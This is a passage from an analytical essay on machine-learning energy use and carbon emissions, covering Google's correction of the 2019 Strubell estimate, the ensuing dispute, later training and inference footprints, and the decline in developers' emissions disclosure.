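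This claim is much weaker than the rest of the correction. The same paper says that the Evolved Transformer reaches a given accuracy with 25% less energy. At that rate, Meena would have emitted about 128 metric tons with the ordinary Transformer, so the Evolved Transformer would have saved 32 metric tons, or 10 times the emissions of the search. Saving 48.5 metric tons would require a reduction of a third, and the authors do not explain the difference.

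The 25% saving may not apply to Meena, because it comes from translation models and Meena was a chatbot about 20 times the size of the Evolved Transformer in that comparison. The advantage that So and colleagues found for their design shrank as models grew, from 0.7 BLEU at 7 million parameters to 0.2 at over 200 million. They thought better tuning might help the larger models, but these results don't establish the saving at Meena's 2.6 billion parameters.

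The calculation also leaves out most of the searching. Before the main search, So and colleagues ran 18 smaller ones to test their method, trying six setups three times each. Fifteen of these took about 6.6 billion steps in total, nearly seven times as many as the main search, and the paper gives no step count for the other three. At the same emissions per step, the fifteen would have emitted about 22 metric tons. Neither the 2019 estimate nor Google's correction includes these emissions.

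Including those trials, the project emitted roughly 25 metric tons. A saving of 32 metric tons would still exceed that, but would be only about 1.3 times as large. Google could reasonably answer that the trials were research into search methods in general and should not all count against one model. But the 2019 paper was mainly concerned with the resources used to develop models, and by its standards the trials belong in the total. That total is still less than a tenth of the paper's estimate of 284 metric tons.

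### Could the authors have known?

In a Twitter thread from 2022 or later, Strubell called the estimates "completely reasonable given the information we had available". She accepted that Google's numbers were "technically more correct", but said this was mainly because the company had proprietary information, such as the carbon intensity of its data centres. In Bender and Hanna's podcast episode *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models* (2023), she similarly said that the paper had been very clear about its assumed hardware and carbon intensity, and had left blanks for TPUs because the information was not available.

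This is a good defence of part of the estimate, because Google had not published the TPU's power draw and the full table does name the P100s. But it does not cover the factor of 18.7, which came from misreading a public paper, and the 2019 paper does not state that its GPU row assumes the bigger model. Carbon intensity is also a poor example, because it is the one assumption that turned out to be almost exactly right.

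Patterson and colleagues at Google accepted some of the blame. They agreed that the necessary details were "scattered in several subsections" of the Evolved Transformer paper. The model size and the use of a single chip appear in the section on the search method, and the batch size appears in the section on datasets. They also credited Strubell and her co-authors with "considerable effort", and concluded that researchers should publish the energy use and emissions of their own large projects so that nobody else has to reconstruct them.

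Patterson (2022) gave a second piece of advice in *Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning*, the slides for a talk: "Check your results with original authors before publishing." The 2019 paper does not mention any contact with So and colleagues, and one email might well have caught the mistake. The advice is sensible, but it depends on the original authors being willing to answer, and a company may not want to disclose its power use. Stating the total energy in the Evolved Transformer paper would have been more reliable.

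### The dispute over conduct

The two sides cooperated at first. The 2021 paper thanks Strubell for several suggestions, including adding data on five large language models, and Ganesh and McCallum for feedback. Strubell told Bender and Hanna that the Google researchers had wanted her to take part in their follow-up work and that she had urged them to report their real numbers. She also described early drafts as an "angry takedown" of her paper and *Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender had co-written.

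In her thread, Strubell made the more serious accusation that Dean and Patterson had used their seniority to try to manipulate a junior researcher and protect their own or the company's reputation. She had joined Google part-time in 2020, and she wrote that her interactions with them soon afterwards were "quite unnerving" and contributed to her decision to leave. She said she was not ready to share the details publicly, so outsiders have little basis for judging this part of the dispute.

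According to Masley, Dean publicly asked Strubell to stop citing the old figure after seeing it in one of her more recent papers, and said it was inflated by more than 3,000 times. Masley adds that she did not update the paper. The 3,000 probably comes from the 2019 paper's first table, where the search estimate is about 3,260 times the figure for one run of Transformer (big). If so, it is the error from mistaking the search for a single training run, not the error in the search estimate itself.

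Strubell objected that Dean kept bringing up the error when it was only loosely relevant. She thought this ignored the difference in power between them and drew attention away from newer estimates and much larger models. She also said that she often cites the Google team's correction. Asking an author to stop using a number that is 88 times too high is ordinary scientific criticism, and it was fair here if her later paper gave the number without the correction. But her complaint is about how often a senior Google executive repeated the point in public, which could be excessive even if the correction is accurate.

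## Does the correction undo the paper's wider warning?

The correction only partly undoes the warning. It removed the 2019 paper's most dramatic example. The average person is responsible for about 5 metric tons of CO2e a year, so a search that emitted 3.2 metric tons was never much of a climate problem. But Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum also warned about the direction of their field, and within five years training a single model emitted about 30 times their mistaken figure of 284 metric tons.

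Google's researchers drew a more hopeful lesson from the episode. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) predicted that total emissions from training would be falling by 2030. The nine people who had written the correction wrote this paper with Urs Hölzle, a senior Google executive.

### The forecast

The forecast depends on four practices, which the authors call the 4Ms:

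- Model: choosing an efficient design can cut the computing by a factor of 5 to 10.
- Machine: chips built for machine learning do 2 to 5 times as much work per watt.
- Mechanization: moving from a company's own server room to a cloud data centre cuts energy use by a factor of 1.4 to 2.
- Map: picking a location with clean electricity cuts gross emissions by a factor of 5 to 10.

Their worked example is a translation model as good as the 2017 Transformer. They start with a P100 GPU in an average data centre, running on the average electricity of 2017. By 2021, Google had used another architecture search to find a design called Primer, which was 4.2 times faster, and its newest TPUs used 13.7 times less energy than the P100. A more efficient data centre cut emissions by a factor of 1.4, and a cleaner grid by a factor of 9. Together, these changes reduce gross emissions by a factor of 747 in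 four years.

Two of those gains are hard to repeat. A data centre with a PUE of 1.1 can save at most another 9% by eliminating its overhead, and a company that already trains on the cleanest grid available has to wait for the grid to improve. The example also assumes the same training job, but the field has moved on to much bigger ones. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, emitted 552 metric tons. That is about 4,000 times as much as one run of Transformer (big), based on Google's measurement of the P100's power.

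Patterson and colleagues answer this with the example of GLaM, a Google language model that came out 18 months after GPT-3. It has seven times as many parameters but uses only 8% of them on each token. GLaM scored higher than GPT-3 on quality, and training it emitted 40 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 14 times less than GPT-3. Training used 2.8 times less energy, and the rest of the reduction came from doing it in Oklahoma, where the electricity was about five times cleaner.

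The critics' best evidence is about Google as a whole. They measured the company's energy use for one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021, and machine learning accounted for 10–15% of it each time. About two-fifths of that went to training, including research and testing, and three-fifths to running finished models (inference). They concluded that machine learning's energy use was "not skyrocketing". They also cited an estimate that data centres worldwide used only 6% more energy in 2018 than in 2010, although their computing capacity had grown by 550%. But Google's total energy use was growing, so machine learning's steady share of it means that its energy use was growing too.

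The title leaves out an important condition. The authors predict a decline if everyone working in machine learning adopts the four practices.

On Bender and Hanna's podcast in 2023, Strubell said she thought the paper was essentially public relations. She said that being wrong about one Google project did not show that emissions across the field would fall. Her stronger objection was that the authors had ignored Jevons' paradox: when something takes less energy to do, people may do so much more of it that total energy use rises.

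### Google's electricity use since then

Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, reported that Google's electricity use rose 37% in 2025, its largest increase ever. Joshi (2026), in *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*, wrote that the total went from 31 to 43 terawatt-hours (TWh) and called the increase a vindication of earlier warnings. The total was 15.4 TWh in 2020.

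Google does not say how much of this is for training, but the older shares give a sense of scale. If machine learning used 10–15% of the company's energy in 2020, that was 1.5–2.3 TWh, including 0.6–0.9 TWh for training. The 12 TWh that Google added in 2025 is at least five times machine learning's 2020 total. If a tenth of the addition went to training, the increase in training energy that year was more than Google used for all training in 2020.

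Whether emissions rose as well depends on the accounting. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* puts Google's 2025 emissions from purchased energy, nearly all of it electricity, at 15.1 million metric tons gross and 2.8 million net. The net figure fell by 3%, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a gross carbon intensity of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour for 2024, which implies roughly 11 million metric tons that year, so the gross figure seems to have risen by about 40%. The 2025 figures work out to about 350 grams per kilowatt-hour. Google has therefore kept its net emissions down by buying clean power, while the grids that supply its data centres are, on average, about as dirty as the year before. A whole company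 evidently cannot get the ninefold gain from location that the worked example shows for one training job.

The forecast also leaves out emissions from making chips and servers. Axios attributes most of the 18% rise in Google's total emissions in 2025 to making AI hardware. Patterson and colleagues had suggested that manufacturing was probably the larger climate problem in information technology, but they pointed to phones and PCs more than servers. Manufacturers made 1.54 billion smartphones and 340 million PCs in 2021, compared with about 10 million servers.

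In July 2024 Jeff Dean was still arguing that critics blamed AI for too much of the growth in data centres. He said in an interview that AI was "a very small portion right now but growing fast" (Goldman, 2024, *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean*). Two years later Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, wrote that the company was building AI infrastructure faster than the grid was getting cleaner. Other companies have similar trouble. *AI race weakens climate pledges at Google, Amazon* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that Amazon's emissions have risen 58% since 2019, and *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Meta is reconsidering its climate goal for 2030.

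The forecast could still come true, since it runs to 2030 and covers only training. But these numbers are very hard to reconcile with a plateau in Google's training energy. Strubell's prediction that total use would rise has held up better. Her explanation is harder to confirm, because many people might have started using better models even if efficiency had not improved.

### Larger than the original error

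Training footprints have also exceeded the 2019 estimate. Most of the figures below come from a table by Luccioni and colleagues, but those for GLaM and GPT-3 come from Patterson and colleagues.

| Model or search | Electricity (MWh) | CO2e (metric tons) | Multiple of 284 t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer search, corrected | 7.5 | 3.2 | 0.01 |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 520 | 30 | 0.1 |
| GLaM (Google) | 456 | 40 | 0.1 |
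| OLMo 2 13B (Ai2) | 157 | 101 | 0.4 |
| Evolved Transformer search, 2019 estimate | 656 | 284 | 1 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 1,287 | 552 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 family (Google) | not given | 1,248 | 4.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 3,500 | 1,354 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | not given | 8,930 | 31 |
| Llama 3 family (Meta) | not given | 11,390 | 40 |

By the 2019 paper's figure for a car's lifetime emissions, training GPT-3 emitted about as much carbon as ten cars, and training Llama 3.1 405B emitted as much as more than 150. The headline that training "a single AI model" emits as much as five cars was badly wrong when it appeared, but it understates the emissions from training the largest models released since.

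All of these figures were calculated rather than simply read from a meter. Google calculated GPT-3's emissions from information that OpenAI and Microsoft had shared, and the Gemma and Llama figures are their developers' own estimates. The figures for GPT-3 and GLaM are gross. Luccioni and colleagues do not say whether the Llama figures are gross or net, but the figures must be gross, because Meta has bought enough renewable energy since 2020 to match all its use, so a net figure would be close to zero. It is unclear whether the Gemma figure is gross or net.

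Training emissions depend heavily on the grid that supplies the electricity. Training GPT-3 took 2.5 times as much electricity as training BLOOM, a model of about the same size, but emitted 18 times as much carbon.

Luccioni and colleagues, who include Strubell, report that the Gemma family emitted over 4 times the estimate of 284 metric tons and the Llama family over 40 times. Their arithmetic is right, but when they discuss the "five cars" claim they don't mention that Google had corrected the estimate to 3.2 metric tons. The Llama family emitted about 3,600 times the corrected figure, which makes the growth look even larger.

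Both ratios compare different kinds of work, however. The architecture search used thousands of mostly short trial runs to find one design, while a family is a set of finished models in several sizes, each with its own full training run. The search figure leaves out the final training of the model the search found, and the family figures generally leave out earlier experiments. Luccioni and colleagues defend the comparison because both are rare jobs that few organizations can afford. That is reasonable, but comparing one finished model with another, such as GPT-3 with Transformer (big), is a better way to measure growth.

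### What the final run leaves out

Strubell et al. also made the less famous claim that development uses far more computing than the final run. Kim, Yoo and Chung's review of the field, *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), makes the related point that a training footprint can vary greatly depending on whether it includes tuning, architecture searches and failed runs.

Strubell et al.'s own project, LISA, used 2,000 times as much computing as training the model once. That ratio cannot hold for the largest models. Two thousand times the emissions from training Llama 3.1 405B would be about 18 million metric tons, more than the gross emissions from all of Google's electricity in 2025. Developers of models this large have to do most of their experiments on smaller versions, so the final run must account for a much larger share of the total computing.

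The final run can still be a poor guide to a company's overall training. GLaM was the largest language model trained in 2021, and its 456 MWh was less than 0.1% of the energy that Google probably used for training in a year. Much of the rest would have gone to unrelated models, so this figure does not show how the energy used to develop GLaM compares with that of its final run. Few researchers have tried to measure that ratio for any model. Luccioni and colleagues single out a study of the OLMo models in which Morrison and colleagues counted development and hardware manufacturing as well as training.

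### Per user or in total?

Masley accepts that models came to use huge amounts of energy but denies that this vindicates the 2019 paper, arguing that the significance of a model's emissions depends on how many people use it. By the same reasoning, nobody can judge the emissions from making Coca-Cola without knowing how many people drink it, and comparing all of its production with one person's car would be absurd. Masley estimates that training a frontier model emits about as much per user as manufacturing one CD.

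If 100 million people used the Llama 3 family, each person's share of its training emissions would be 114 grams of CO2e, a tiny fraction of anyone's yearly emissions. But the share is this small only if many people use the models, and developers keep replacing them. Meta followed Llama 3 with Llama 4 a year later, so users are responsible for a share of each new generation, as well as of any models that never attract many users.

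Patterson and colleagues make the somewhat different argument that a large model such as GPT-3 does not need retraining for every new task, and that other developers may reuse an efficient design hundreds or thousands of times. They also say that flights to two big machine-learning conferences in 2019, which about 22,000 people attended, probably emitted 10 to 100 times as much as training all the models in their article.

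The obvious reply is that warming depends on total emissions, however many people share them. Bender gave a looser version of this argument on the podcast, saying that the footprints are big enough to think about, whatever their exact size. The argument does not work for the architecture search. It is more convincing for Llama 3, whose training emitted as much as about 700 Americans do in a year, and still more convincing for Google's electricity use.

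Emissions per user help to show whether AI is unusually wasteful compared with other products, and Masley is probably right that training is not. Total emissions show how much AI adds to warming. Masley does not dispute that computing is reaching "truly industrial levels" of energy use, but he thinks this should be allowed if people value computing that much, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much AI is worth.

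### From training to use

Most of the energy now probably goes to running models rather than training them. Inference already used three-fifths of Google's machine-learning energy in 2019–2021, and Kim and colleagues cite estimates that it may account for more than 90% of the computing for large language models.

Elsworth and colleagues, including Patterson and Dean, measured the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025 at 0.24 watt-hours, about as much energy as nine seconds of television. That figure covers the AI chips, the computers around them, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and cooling. It leaves out training, the user's own device and the networks that carry the prompt. They put net emissions at 0.03 grams of CO2e per prompt, which would be about 0.09 grams at Google's gross carbon intensity.

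At this rate, the electricity used to train GPT-3 would be enough to answer about 5.4 billion prompts. Language models handle billions of requests a day, according to Kim and colleagues, so the world's users might send that many in a few days. This comparison is rough because the median barely reflects the heaviest requests. Elsworth and colleagues chose it because a small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy. They do not publish the average or the number of prompts, so nobody outside Google can calculate total energy use from their result.

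Elsworth and colleagues also found that the energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year. Google's total electricity use rose 27% in 2024 and 37% in 2025. Elsworth and colleagues write that although a single prompt has little effect, the scale of use makes it essential to keep reducing the environmental impact.

### The call for disclosure

Both sides of the dispute wanted developers to publish their energy and emissions figures, and for a few years more of them did. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. Before 2019, no developer had directly reported a model's energy use or emissions. The share that did so peaked at 10% in 2022, then fell sharply as companies became more secretive about their products. By early 2025, most new models came with too little information for outsiders even to estimate these figures.

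The disclosure record looks worse when weighted by use. In May 2025, Luccioni and colleagues checked the 20 most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Only one, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had directly reported environmental data. Models with no disclosure processed 84% of the text.

Even the published figures need checking. The table by Luccioni and colleagues lists 356 MWh of energy and 14 metric tons of carbon emissions for Meta's first Llama 7B model, which would require electricity that emits about a tenth as much carbon per kilowatt-hour as the American average. Luccioni had said on the podcast that Meta used that average to calculate its emissions, so the 356 is probably a slip for about 36.

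Company reports do not show how much of their emissions come from AI. Ernst & Young's schedules break down Google's emissions by region and type of gas, but have no separate line for AI. In 2023 Luccioni complained that whenever she cited such reports, people objected that nobody knew how much of the total was due to AI.

She and her co-authors now want governments to require reports for each model, based on gross emissions. They say this would fit with provisions already in the EU's AI Act. Kim and colleagues report that European policymakers are exploring further rules on AI's environmental impact.
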